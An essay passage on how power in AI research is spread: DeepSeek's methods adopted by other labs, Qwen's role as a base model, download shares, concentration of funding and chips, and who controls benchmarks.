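A model normally keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to as it writes. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses that record, and reported that its new model needed 93% less memory for the record than an earlier model did. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2, and the French developer Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3. Alibaba adopted another DeepSeek method, the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, for its Qwen3 models.

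These examples show ideas moving from smaller laboratories to larger companies and to direct competitors. It is harder to say how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken from DeepSeek, because they disclose little about their training. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Ideas have also moved from the rest of the field to the companies that do the largest training runs. But Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found in *Who is leading in AI?* that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind large language models. The study predates DeepSeek's best-known work, so the balance may have shifted, though outsiders would have to contribute much more to match what those three companies had already done.

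### Whose models others build on

A Stanford group started from Meta's LLaMA when it made Alpaca in 2023. By 2025 researchers were more likely to start from a Chinese model. The American-led projects *s1*, OpenThoughts, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith all trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which came in many sizes and was already good at mathematics and code.

Downloads show a similar shift. In late 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of model downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, slightly more than American developers' 16%. Downloads are a rough measure, because an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a company that runs a model for millions of users may fetch it once. But together with the research projects, they suggest Chinese developers now provide much of the material others work with.

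Researchers' use of Qwen gives Alibaba some of the influence that Google had with BERT. When researchers test a new training method on Qwen, they learn what works for Qwen, and Alibaba can use the results in its next version. A method that works on one family of models may fail on another, so a field that relies on a single family can draw conclusions that are too general. If Alibaba stopped releasing new weights, researchers would have to choose another model or work with an ageing one.

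### Capability, resources and measurement

A few companies have the most capable models at any time, but their positions change, and others reach the same level within months. According to Quartz's report on Stanford HAI's survey, the best American model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Even so, not everyone can use equally good models, because some developers give their strongest ones only to selected customers.

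Funding and computing power are concentrated, and sharing research does little to change that. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Quartz. The Chinese figure excludes government funds, which have invested an estimated $184 billion in the country's AI companies since 2000. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. A university can publish a dataset or a more efficient method, but a company with more chips can usually get more out of it.

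The power to choose what is measured is the easiest of the three for outsiders to gain. A group at Princeton wrote SWE-bench with little money, and within a year OpenAI was paying to improve it. But writing a test gives a group only part of that power. OpenAI commissioned most of FrontierMath, Arena's operators decide how often voters see each model, and developers decide which scores to announce. A university group may therefore write a good test and have no say in whether a company publishes a poor result on it.

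Koch and colleagues recommend giving researchers at less wealthy institutions substantial funding to create datasets, because encouragement alone may not change whose datasets people use. Besiroglu and colleagues propose publicly funded computing for work that companies may neglect, such as studying how large models behave and making them safer. Funding datasets would probably cost much less than providing computing, since Cottier estimates that data made up only a small part of the cost of GPT-3.
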